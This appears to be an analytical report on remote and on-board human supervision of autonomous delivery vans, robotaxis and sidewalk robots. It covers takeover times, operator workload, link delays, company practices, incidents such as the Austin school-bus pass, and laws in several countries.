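Researchers usually measure takeover time from the vehicle's takeover request to the person's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on such handovers inside cars. The averages below come from studies it cites.

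| Situation | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Real cars from four manufacturers, 1,143 takeovers | 1.14 s |
| 520 cases from published studies | 2.72 s |
| Young drivers with no other task, light traffic | 2.58 s |
| Young drivers with no other task, heavy traffic | 3.52 s |
| Older drivers who were reading, light traffic | 4.33 s |

In published studies, the average time drivers took to respond to a request to take control ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers respond much more slowly than average, so a system designed around the average would fail many people. Earlier warnings improve the outcome up to a point, but drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

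These response times make supervisors look faster than they would be without a prompt, because timing starts when the vehicle signals for a takeover. A vehicle that has not detected a pedestrian gives no signal, so the supervisor first has to notice that something is wrong. A fast response isn't necessarily a good one. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier findings that takeover quality also depends on mental load and on how well the driver understands the situation.

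### Trust after a long run without errors

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports test-track experiments with 106 drivers and highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the driver had to avoid. Twenty-one of 76 drivers (28%) crashed with their eyes on the object, and neither reminders to supervise nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented these crashes. Only drivers with high trust in the automation crashed, and some of them never put their hands on the wheel.

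The drivers had seen the object but apparently expected the car to deal with it. A camera that tracks where a supervisor is looking, like the one Uber added after the Tempe crash, would have rated them as attentive. It can detect that a safety driver is watching television, but not that the driver trusts the car too much.

A visible failure makes people more careful, but not for long. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had 40 people make three simulated motorway drives of about 15 minutes each, during which they could watch a video. On the third drive, the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by about a third after the first failure. Among those who experienced the failures early in the drive, trust had fully recovered by the end, and attention to the road had dropped back to its starting level. One such incident is therefore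 unlikely to keep a supervisor alert for the rest of a shift.

The same experiment gives some support to human judgement. In heavy rain, with slight swerves and money apparently at stake, participants looked at the video 27% of the time instead of 42%, and took control 3.3 times per drive instead of 1.3. People adapt to danger they can perceive, but a supervisor in an office doesn't feel a van swerve and may not notice that the road is wet.

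### Watching from a distance

*Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at roadworks, lists delay and the lack of sound and physical sensation among the main difficulties. A supervisor may not hear a shout or feel an impact. Video also flattens depth, and the cameras may not cover the area beside the wheels. Mutzenich (2022) considers it inevitable that remote operators will have poorer situation awareness (knowledge of what is around the vehicle and what may happen next) than someone on board.

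Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research in which visually distracted drivers needed about 7 seconds to regain that awareness. A supervisor who switches to a new vehicle starts with less of it, since a distracted driver at least knows which road the car is on.

Earlier estimates of how many vehicles one person can watch ranged from two to twelve. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) tested 24 people at Coventry University, who each monitored three, five, seven and nine simulated vehicles in separate 15-minute trials. They only had to spot vehicles that might need help and pass them to a colleague. Their awareness peaked at five vehicles, and they monitored best with five to seven. They coped with nine for a while. With only three, they tended to interfere when nothing was wrong, so assigning fewer vehicles to each person is not necessarily safer.

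How many vehicles one person should supervise depends on how often the vehicles need attention. In the Coventry experiment, each vehicle produced a doubtful situation about once every 10 minutes, so a person supervising five faced one every two minutes. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026) mentions commercial proposals for one person to supervise more than 30 vehicles. At the rate in the experiment, 30 vehicles would produce a doubtful situation every 20 seconds, and as each lasted 51 seconds on average, two or three would usually be in progress at once. If each vehicle needed attention only once an hour, 30 vehicles would produce the same workload as the five in the experiment, but the supervisor would have more screens to watch and would see trouble on each one less often.

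*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) reports that participants in this experiment helped 92% of the time when a vehicle's message asked for help, and left the vehicle alone 94% of the time when it didn't. Leaving it alone was often correct, because many of the stops were harmless. But the results also suggest that a vehicle that doesn't detect its own mistake, like the van on the wrong side of the road in Xi'an, may get no help from a person watching it.

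Participants also intervened more the longer a vehicle stood still. More than half of their needless interventions came while passengers were getting in or out, when participants couldn't tell how the stop was progressing. A delivery van waiting for a customer could cause the same uncertainty. If the supervisor then has someone drive the van remotely, that adds a new risk.

### Why a remote supervisor usually can't make the emergency stop

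Video takes time to reach a remote driver, and the braking command takes time to reach the vehicle. Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025), in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, cite round-trip delays of 70 to 150 milliseconds on a 4G network in city trials. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports much longer delays on another 4G link, about 300 milliseconds from the vehicle to the operator and 100 milliseconds back.

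A short, steady delay may do little harm to ordinary driving. Musicant and colleagues had 29 students drive a simulated city route with pedestrian crossings and overtaking. The students did not perform significantly worse with a delay of 150 milliseconds than with one of 50, although a modest effect could have gone undetected in such a small group. In an earlier experiment the researchers describe, a delay of 500 milliseconds cut driving speed by 30% and made the vehicle stray about two and a half times as far from its path. *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a review, considers delay that is both long and variable the hardest kind to handle, because the operator cannot learn to allow for it.

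An emergency stop allows much less delay. In the earlier example of a van travelling at 40 km/h when someone steps out 20 m ahead, the brakes must act within about a second. The table adds the 0.4-second link delay to several human response times, for the case where the ADS does not brake.

| Remote supervisor | Time before the brakes act | Distance needed to stop | Outcome for a person 20 m ahead |
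|---|---|---|---|
| Already watching this van, reacts in 1.0 s | 1.4 s | 24 m | Hit at 28 km/h |
| Already watching this van, reacts in 1.5 s | 1.9 s | 30 m | Hit at 40 km/h |
| Answers an alarm in the average takeover time, 2.72 s | 3.1 s | 43 m | Hit at 40 km/h |
| Turns from another vehicle and needs 7 s to grasp the scene | 7.4 s | 91 m | Hit at 40 km/h |

The last row is pessimistic for a person in plain view, since the supervisor doesn't need to understand a whole junction before pressing a stop button. But the first two rows are optimistic, because a supervisor who divides their attention evenly between five vans watches each one only a fifth of the time. Even with a perfect data link, the supervisor who takes 1.5 seconds would be too late.

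Sidewalk robots are slower but operate closer to people. At 1.8 m/s, a robot travels 2.5 m in 1.4 seconds, often more than the distance to the nearest pedestrian.

### Questions from a stationary vehicle

Once a vehicle has stopped safely, a slow answer from the supervisor causes a delay but does not lengthen the stopping distance. The supervisor can look around, change cameras or call a colleague. Even so, experiments show that the supervisor may give the wrong answer.

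Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness*, asked 37 volunteers to help a simulated driverless shuttle turn left across traffic after it lost its traffic-light signal. The shuttle waited while the participant looked for a gap between oncoming cars, cyclists and pedestrians, then crossed when the participant pressed a button. Fog cut visibility to 25 m in half the trials, and the display used the vehicle's sensor data to draw boxes around relevant road users in half the trials.

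Participants took an average of 23 seconds to decide without the boxes and 28 seconds with them, including the wait for a suitable gap. In clear weather there were about 0.11 collisions per turn. Fog raised this to 0.41 without the boxes, but with them it stayed at 0.11. (The paper defines the measure as a percentage of trials, but some values reach 1.5, so it seems to count collisions.) Participants who decided faster had more collisions, and Schrank and colleagues advise against giving remote assistants urgent tasks or time limits.

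A collision in roughly one in nine clear-weather turns would be intolerable on a street, but participants risked nothing in the simulator, and some may have been reckless. The person's decision was also final in the experiment, whereas an ADS that receives remote assistance can reject a dangerous instruction. That check is essential because what the supervisor sees is already out of date. During a 0.4-second delay, an oncoming car at 40 km/h moves 4.4 m and a pedestrian about half a metre. The ADS should therefore choose when to cut across moving traffic, while a supervisor is better suited to questions whose answers stay true for a minute, such as whether a lane is blocked or whether a police officer has waved the van through.

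### What helps

Good alerts have the clearest benefit, and the boxes in the fog are the best example, though the boxes work only if the sensors have detected the person. Alerts can also make people passive. In the Coventry experiment, an amber border meant that a vehicle had been stationary for 10 seconds and was probably fine. It reduced both needless interventions and wanted ones. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. A delivery van could do this by stopping and sounding an alarm when its sensors disagree, instead of carrying on a little more slowly.

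Short shifts are a sensible precaution, but their effect is limited. A half-hour watch stays within the limit that Bainbridge cited, but most of the decline in vigilance happens in the first 15 minutes. Changing supervisors more often would create more periods when the new person doesn't yet know what the vehicles are doing. Varying the work might do more, for example by alternating between watching vehicles and responding to their requests for help, because vigilance falls when events are rare and the work is undemanding. Bainbridge also suggested regular practice, either by controlling the real process for a short time in each shift or by using a simulator.

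Companies can plant test events to see whether supervisors notice them. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Companies could show recorded or simulated incidents on the supervisor's screen without making a real vehicle malfunction, though a supervisor busy with a fake incident could miss a real one. They would have to repeat the tests, because attention quickly returned to normal in Ebinger and colleagues' experiment. Companies would also learn how often their own supervisors miss the test events.

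The most reliable protection is to hand control to a person only when the vehicle is stationary. Bainbridge made nearly the same recommendation in 1983. She argued that where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically, and that a person can take over the job only if the process can wait several minutes. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they shouldn't build the system.

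### From volunteers to trained staff

Few of these experiments resemble a working shift. McWilliams and Ward list 20 papers on vigilance in partly automated driving, of which only two used real roads, and no drive lasted longer than an hour. The Coventry trials ended after 15 minutes, about when vigilance would be levelling off, so they can't show whether five vehicles is still a good number to supervise in the sixth hour of a shift.

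Trained staff should do better than volunteers at some tasks, because they know the controls, the streets and how the vehicles behave, and they could learn to judge distances on a screen. In the study by Schrank and colleagues, participants experienced each condition only twice, and the researchers noted that hardly any professional remote operators were available to study. *Operating in the Unknown* (2025), a simulator experiment on delay, rated its participants' performance "good enough" but called for studies of real remote operation.

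Training is less likely to cure boredom or misplaced trust, and it can't shorten the link delay. Volunteers know that researchers are watching and that something will probably happen within the hour, while an employee may go weeks without seeing a dangerous failure. The safety driver in Tempe was doing a paid job and still looked at a phone. The laboratory figures may therefore understate how skilfully trained staff handle a vehicle's request and overstate how reliably they notice failures the vehicle hasn't reported.

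## Remote supervision in service and the laws that require it

Most companies have their remote staff wait for a vehicle to request help, and don't rely on them to notice its mistakes. Much of the public evidence comes from an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey, who asked seven American companies in February 2026 how their remote staff work. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) compares the companies' replies. Markey wants federal oversight of these staff, partly because some work overseas, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

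### What remote staff may do

Waymo's remote staff work as a pool and don't watch particular cars. When the ADS encounters something ambiguous, it sends them a question, and someone trained for that kind of question answers, on average within seconds. Waymo's reply to Markey describes tasks ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The ADS stays in control throughout, usually resolves the question before anyone answers, and can reject the advice. A more senior team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, police and towing.

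Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The volunteers in the Coventry experiment monitored best with five to seven vehicles, but unlike Waymo's staff, they had to watch all their vehicles.

Waymo's staffing also limits how often its cars can get help. With 70 people on duty at all times, remote staff work 11,760 hours a week. The cars make about 400,000 paid trips and drive 4 million miles in that time, which leaves about 106 seconds of staff time per trip. If each request took 30 seconds, staff could answer at most three or four per trip, or one every 2.8 miles. The real number is probably much lower, since staff need spare time to answer quickly.

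Tesla's remote staff can do more. They can change a robotaxi's path, nudge it forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). They can take over only when the car is stopped or almost stopped. The 10 mph limit reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, since the much lighter machine in the Swiss crash tests could seriously injure a child at a lower speed.

Nuro, which designed the R2 delivery van and now offers its ADS to carmakers and transport companies, limits remote staff to giving advice. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, does the same and compares the job to that of a dispatcher advising a human driver. If nobody answers a request, the lorry is meant to stop safely by itself, for example by leaving the freeway.

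Sidewalk-robot companies seem to involve people more. Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, describes supervisors who monitor the fleet by video and help robots at crossings or when they get stuck. The company warns investors that human supervision could itself lead to safety incidents. Its newest robots can reach 11 mph (18 km/h). At that speed, a robot travels 2 m during a 0.4-second link delay.

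Coco's operators can take control of a robot. *One Operator Manages Many Robots*, a page on the investment research site Sacra, cites an interview in which a Coco executive described the goal of having one operator manage several robots at a time. Operators would step in only for unusual situations and, when idle, switch to other robots, even in other countries.

Using people for fewer road crossings can save a company a lot of money. If a person spent 30 seconds on each of Starship's 125,000 daily crossings, the company would need about 1,040 hours of remote work a day. If people helped with only 1% of crossings, it would need about 10 hours. Starship Technologies' *Leading the world in autonomous delivery* repeats the "99% autonomous" claim, but we can't tell from that claim where the real figure lies between these two.

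Chinese operating companies have staff who watch their vans on screens in an office, according to *无人配送车如何罚谁担责？* (黄婉琼, 2026), an article in a legal newspaper from Jiangxi province. The article doesn't give the number of vans each person watches.

| Company | When a person gets involved | The most that person may do | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | The ADS requests advice | Suggest a path, or in rare cases move a stopped car at 2 mph | Undisclosed, but about 43 cars in the fleet for each person on duty |
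| Nuro | The ADS is uncertain | Give limited advice | Undisclosed |
| Tesla | The ADS or a passenger requests help | Drive at up to 10 mph | Undisclosed |
| Serve | A robot reaches a difficult crossing or gets stuck | Help the robot past the difficulty | Not stated |
| Coco | A robot meets an unusual situation | Drive the robot | Several, as an aim |
| Starship | Not stated for the current robots | Take control, according to older information for campus customers | Not stated |
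| Chinese van companies | Staff watch screens | Send remote commands | Not stated |

Continuous monitoring is possible when the fleet is small. A driverless bus line in Tampere, Finland, has run without a safety driver since 24 June 2026. *Driverless robot bus* (Tamminen, 2026) describes staff who follow the buses in real time over a constant audio and video link and can intervene. The buses are slow, carry up to 12 passengers and keep to one route. A delivery company could supervise a few vans on fixed routes in the same way, but the cost per parcel would be much higher than with help on request.

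### What the companies keep secret

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often remote staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that it isn't material to how well the automated driving system performs. May Mobility, a shuttle company, argued that firms measure interventions differently, so comparing their numbers could be misleading. Motional, a robotaxi developer, reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. Without the total number of interactions, those shares don't show whether its vehicles need less help.

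The companies' argument is reasonable, because a cautious vehicle that often requests help may be safer than one that never does. But without the number of requests, outsiders can't judge whether 70 people are enough for Waymo's fleet. To judge the risk to pedestrians, it would be more useful to know how often staff give wrong answers and how often vehicles fail to request help when they should.

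The companies disclosed more about delay. The average one-way delays they reported range from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 milliseconds for video from Motional's vehicles. Waymo's median is 150 milliseconds for staff in Arizona and Michigan and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines, who make up about half of its remote staff. Tesla, which allows its remote staff to drive its vehicles, gave no figure.

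Using overseas staff adds a tenth of a second of delay, which makes little difference when a Waymo car is waiting for their answer but would be a safety risk if they had to brake. Markey's office treats the delay as a safety risk, but its other objection seems stronger. Staff in the Philippines hold local driving licences, so they may not have passed a test on American road rules, although Waymo trains them on those rules.

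Working hours also vary. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility gives its staff a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Long shifts matter less if staff only answer requests than if they have to watch for trouble. Waymo lets staff log out whenever they are tired, retrains them every six months, and immediately withdraws their certification if they make a mistake. In 2025 the German testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme and confirmed that it followed industry guidelines. An audit of procedures doesn't show how often staff make mistakes, so a published error rate is still needed.

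### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus on the other side of the road. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which does not yet give a probable cause.

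The ADS stopped correctly, then broke the law because of the remote human's answer. The drivers at the scene did no better, since four vehicles passed the bus before the Waymo did and a fifth followed it. The Waymo had been the first vehicle to stop.

Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that an ADS will ignore dangerous advice. The assurance is more credible when a remote assistant suggests a path, because the ADS can check the path for people and vehicles and refuse to take it. In this case, the ADS requested help because it could not reliably determine whether the bus's signals were on, so it had little basis for rejecting the assistant's answer. The car could presumably still have braked for a child it detected, but the law requires drivers to stop because children may appear too late for braking to prevent a collision.

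The office also asked whether a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence could explain the mistake. Neither seems likely, since the car was standing still and the agent was in Michigan. Moving all remote staff to the United States would not have prevented it.

When it is unclear whether a bus's signals are on, Waymo could keep the car stationary until the bus moves off or two people agree that the signals are off. The car may hit a child if it wrongly passes the bus, and waiting needlessly delays it by only a minute or two. A second person would help less if both were looking at the same unclear picture.

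Remote staff can't be blamed for the whole pattern. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year when Waymo recalled its software in December 2025, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. It was followed by the pass on 12 January, another reported on 14 January, and a third on 25 March, which Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) describes. Of these three, NTSB has published details of a remote assistant's mistake only for the 12 January pass.

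### Help after a crash or a breakdown

Remote staff have been more useful once a vehicle has stopped. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit the child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. The agent had time to do this because the car stopped in its lane almost immediately after the impact. In Tallinn, by contrast, Starship's support team may not have been involved for about ten minutes.

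Help on request works badly when many vehicles need it at once. Supporters of a bill to regulate remote staff, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), say a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused about 1,500 Waymo stoppages. They say cars blocked fire engines and ambulances, and some emergency staff who called for help waited on hold for up to 53 minutes. If every stoppage had needed one 30-second answer, 70 people could have handled them all in about 11 minutes. So either many cars needed more than a short answer, or too few people were available to take the calls.

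Driverless vehicles sometimes need help in person. In August 2025, one became stranded near a grass fire in Redwood City, California, and nobody could redirect it. A highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get in and move it, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* (Office of Senator Dave Cortese).

People can also cause damage when they take control. The Baltic Times reports that an operator in Helsinki took over an automated bus to pass a rubbish truck and scraped a parked car. The bus's maker called it a mistake by an experienced operator. That operator may well have been on board rather than working remotely. In Chicago, a remote operator sent a Coco robot through a glass bus shelter.

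### What the law expects the human to do

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. A "technical supervisor" must be able to approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes and switch off the automated driving system, and must respond when the vehicle reports a fault. The law does not require the supervisor to watch the vehicle constantly, and the vehicle must be able to stop safely by itself.

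Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts the main duties on companies. A vehicle may travel with nobody on board in charge of it only if a licensed operator oversees the journey and is responsible for detecting and responding to problems. A company must also be responsible for how the automated driving system drives. Vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a stricter standard than matching the average driver. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

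Since April 2023, Japan's Road Traffic Act has put small delivery robots in a separate class, the remotely operated small vehicle, and treated them much like pedestrians. The robots may travel at up to 6 km/h and must have an emergency stop device, and the operating company must notify the authorities before using them. The remote operator must not endanger others. The low speed limit probably protects pedestrians more than the remote operator does, because it applies even when the operator is too slow to react. But a robot moving at 6 km/h can still injure a small child.

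On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules that treat remote driving and remote assistance differently. Remote drivers need a special permit, but remote assistants need only a driving licence, according to *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley. An earlier draft of the rules would have required permits for both. The agent whose answer sent the car past the bus in the Austin case was a remote assistant, and so would have needed only a driving licence under these rules.

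The new rules also require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. Officials can order vehicles out of an area during an emergency.

A later Californian law, SB 1246, deals with what happens when vehicles get stuck. The governor signed it in September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) summarises its main requirements:

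- Companies must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they may need at once.
- Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California.
- Companies must send a local technician immediately after a crash or when emergency services request one.
- Remote staff must be able to switch off a commercial vehicle without manual controls, put it in neutral or move it as emergency services direct.

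The requirement for vehicles without manual controls matters most for cabless delivery vans, which a police officer can't get into and drive away. The location rule applies to remote drivers, so Waymo could apparently keep its remote assistants in the Philippines.

The March 2026 version of the bill was much stricter. It would have required at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, and a technician at the scene within 10 minutes. At that ratio, Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, instead of about 70. Companies objected that 10 minutes was impossible on highways with more than 60 miles between exits. The summary of the final law contains neither requirement. The ratio would not have applied to delivery vans. It also might not have improved safety, since the Coventry volunteers tended to intervene unnecessarily when they watched only three vehicles.

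China's Ministry of Public Security issued the standard GA/T 2388-2026, which took effect on 1 July 2026. 黄婉琼 calls it the first national standard to cover every kind of driverless delivery vehicle. It sets technical requirements for things such as speed and obstacle avoidance, and gives companies until August 2027 to make existing vans comply. But it is only advisory, so police can use it to judge whether a van is acceptable but can't issue a fine under it.

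In May 2026, police in Jiangxi stopped a van that had home-made number plates and had left its approved route. They could seize the van and summon the company, but the province had no specific penalty for either violation.

The standard's data requirement could be very useful to investigators. A van must record at least the 90 seconds before a crash or failure, including its speed, what its sensors detected and any commands from a remote supervisor, and the company must keep the data for at least a year. That would cover the 5.6 seconds between the Uber car's first detection of Elaine Herzberg and the impact. But a recording that ended at the impact would not show the vehicle dragging someone or driving away afterward, as happened in San Francisco and Tallinn.

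### AB 33 and the drivers' unions

California's AB 33 would have gone further by requiring a person on board. Assembly Majority Leader Cecilia Aguiar-Curry introduced the bill in December 2024. The Assembly passed it in June 2025 by 57 votes to 7, with 15 members not voting (Office of Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, 2025).

The last version of the bill in CalMatters' *AB 33* (2025), dated 30 June 2025, would have banned automated vehicles from delivering goods to homes or businesses on public roads without a "human safety operator" trained to operate the vehicle and shut it off. Companies would have paid $10,000 for a first violation and $25,000 for each later one, and could have lost their permits. This version dropped an earlier exemption for restaurant meals. A DMV report on safety and jobs would have been due in 2031 at the earliest, and driverless deliveries would then still have needed a new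 law.

AB 33 never reached a final vote in the California Senate. A senator had it moved to the inactive file on 9 September 2025, and the two-year session has since ended. The AGORA database of AI policies lists the bill as defunct in its entry *California AB 33 (Autonomous Vehicles 2024)*.

It was the third attempt in three years to require a human in some automated commercial vehicles. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar bill for heavy lorries in 2023. His reason, quoted in Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*, was that the DMV already had enough power to regulate these lorries. He vetoed another lorry bill in 2024, as the California Air Resources Board's *2024* (2024) records. In April 2026, the DMV's rules allowed companies to apply to run driverless lorries in the state.

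Aguiar-Curry argued that AB 33 would provide human oversight where it matters most, in neighbourhoods and business districts. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, she pointed to automated vehicles that had crashed, stopped suddenly or got in the way of emergency services. The bill's text also gave an economic reason, that automated deliveries threatened the livelihoods of thousands of Californian drivers.

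These two aims would lead to different laws. A law written only for safety could have exempted a fleet with a good enough record, or allowed a remote supervisor for a slow van. AB 33 would have required a person in every vehicle for years, whatever its crash rate. It would also have effectively banned existing cabless vans, which have no seat for an operator.

The person on board could have slowed the van near a school or helped after a collision. But the Uber crash showed that a safety driver may not be watching the road, and the bill's definition of an operator covered training and qualifications but not attention.

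The Teamsters, who represent lorry and delivery drivers, sued the DMV in August 2026 over its rules for driverless lorries. The union says the rules could eventually put around 400,000 people out of work (Bonk, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*, 2026). Mark Dalton of the free-market R Street Institute accuses the union of blocking the kind of technology it once adapted to (*Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it*, 2026).

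Unions and companies both have money at stake, since unions want to keep their members' jobs and companies buy driverless vehicles largely to avoid paying drivers. A service workers' union sponsored SB 1246, but police chiefs and firefighters, whose jobs driverless vehicles don't threaten, also supported it. Their support is better evidence than the union's that stuck vehicles are a real problem.

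The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would override state laws on automated vehicles and allow some of these vehicles to have no manual controls. The California committee considered it speculative whether the bill would pass.

### Who is answerable after a crash

| Place | Who answers first for an injury | Position of the remote supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The vehicle's keeper, usually the operating company, without proof of fault | Has defined legal duties, and the keeper must insure them |
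| Britain | The vehicle's insurer, which can then recover the money from whoever was at fault | Works for a licensed operator that regulators can punish |
| Japan, small robots | The company or remote operator, under ordinary civil law | Must not endanger others |
| California | The company, under ordinary injury law | Remote drivers need a permit, while remote assistants need only a licence |
| China | The operating company, in current practice | Is not legally a driver |

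The German and British laws are easiest for an injured pedestrian, who doesn't have to find out whether the software, a sensor or a remote supervisor was to blame before claiming compensation. In China, police officials similarly send the victim to the operating company first. But 黄婉琼 reports that this works well only if the van counts as a motor vehicle with compulsory insurance. Otherwise, the victim depends on the company's commercial insurance and its assets, as people hurt in the Qingdao crash might have had to.

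Most traffic laws punish the driver, but California's new rules let police cite the company for a moving violation. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told ABC7 News that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, but that a count of its violations might still influence it. That seems right, because regulators could use a record of repeated violations to restrict a fleet.

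The Chinese lawyer Guo Lei thinks prosecutors would struggle to apply the ordinary crime of causing a traffic accident when nobody was driving. Managers could instead be guilty of a workplace safety crime if, for instance, they knowingly used a dangerous system or provided no remote supervision. The law has not settled what happens to a remote supervisor who sees that a van is about to hit someone and fails to stop it. For now, the supervisor faces only discipline from the employer.

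A human on board can receive most of the blame for a crash. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. They did not charge Uber, although the NTSB had listed the company's poor supervision among the causes. AB 33 did not specify who would be liable if the safety operator it called for failed to prevent a crash, so delivery workers could have been blamed in the same way.

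### Whether the rules have reduced injuries

There seems to be no evidence yet that any of these rules has reduced injuries. SB 1246 does not take effect until 2028, China's standard is new and advisory, and Britain is still introducing its system. Germany's and Japan's rules are older but have so far applied to fairly small fleets.

Even if a rule halved the rate of pedestrian injuries, researchers would need many years of data to detect the change. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at 95% confidence, they would need enough driving to expect about 47 injury crashes before the rule, and the same amount of driving after it. At Waymo's rate of seven such crashes in 271 million miles, each period would have to cover about 1.8 billion miles. At 4 million miles a week, each period would last nearly nine years.

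Response times are much easier to measure. SB 1246 requires companies to report every quarter how they respond to crashes, obstructions and calls from emergency services, and how quickly their technicians arrive. The DMV must publish summaries of these reports, which researchers could use to check whether help arrives sooner after 2028. The March version of the bill would also have required monthly figures on how often remote staff or technicians took control, but the summary of the final law doesn't mention them. A wrong answer like the one in Austin might therefore not appear in the data unless it led to a crash or a blocked road.

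## Arguments for and against requiring human judgement

People who call for "human oversight" of driverless delivery may mean any of four things, and a law that ensures one may not provide any of the others.

| Meaning | What a person does | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Control from moment to moment | Drives, or watches one vehicle closely enough to brake for it | About a second |
| Help on request | Answers a question from a vehicle that has stopped or slowed | Seconds to minutes |
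| Authority over the fleet | Reroutes, limits or halts many vehicles | Minutes to months |
| Answerability afterwards | Explains what happened, pays compensation or accepts punishment | Months to years |

California's failed AB 33 would have required a person in every delivery vehicle without specifying who would be responsible for a crash. Conversely, a company can accept full liability for vehicles that nobody monitors. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) draws a related distinction between "hands on the wheel" control, which includes safety drivers and remote operators, and control by design, through testing, permits and data recorders.

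### Meaningful human control

The best-known theory of what makes oversight worth having comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but had no detailed account of what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered one. It argues that being "in the loop" is not enough, because someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on has too little information and too few options to control the outcome.

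They propose two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or works with the system is able to understand what it can do, and also that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

Tracking covers situations that have not yet happened. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that distinguished photographs of wolves from those of huskies by the snow in the background. It gave the right answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar weakness because it did not allow for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk.

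Neither condition requires a person to be nearby or to act at the time. The reasons of designers and lawmakers count as well as those of operators. Changing the street can also help, for example by giving a separate lane to vehicles that can't deal safely with pedestrians. A van in such a lane could therefore be under meaningful human control with nobody watching it. The Uber car arguably wasn't under such control, even with a safety driver at the wheel.

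The theory also explains how a gap in responsibility can arise between two people. In one of the philosophers' examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but leave the decision to use it to commanders, who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Similarly, Uber knew about its software's one-second braking delay but left the safety driver to compensate for it.

Meaningful control does not guarantee good behaviour. A robot that carries out a reckless company's wishes could meet both conditions. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* raises another problem, which is deciding which reasons a system should track. A customer wants a hot meal, the company wants a cheap trip, and a wheelchair user wants a clear pavement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose that automated vehicles follow the traffic rules that public authorities set, plus some unwritten conventions.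 Lawmakers would still have to choose between these interests when writing the rules.

### Rare situations outrun testing

The case for requiring a human usually begins with situations that nobody thought to test. Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, describe how a self-driving car from the Google project that became Waymo came across a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom. They doubt that any simulation would have included her. Road testing before launch can't fill the gap either. *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017) reports that researchers at RAND, an American research institute, found that driving enough miles to prove safety would take decades or longer.

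Suppose an odd situation arises once in 10 million miles. A company that tests for 1 million miles has a 90% chance (e^−0.1) of never meeting it. If the company then runs 10,000 vans that each drive 50 km a day, 300 days a year, the fleet will meet it about nine times a year.

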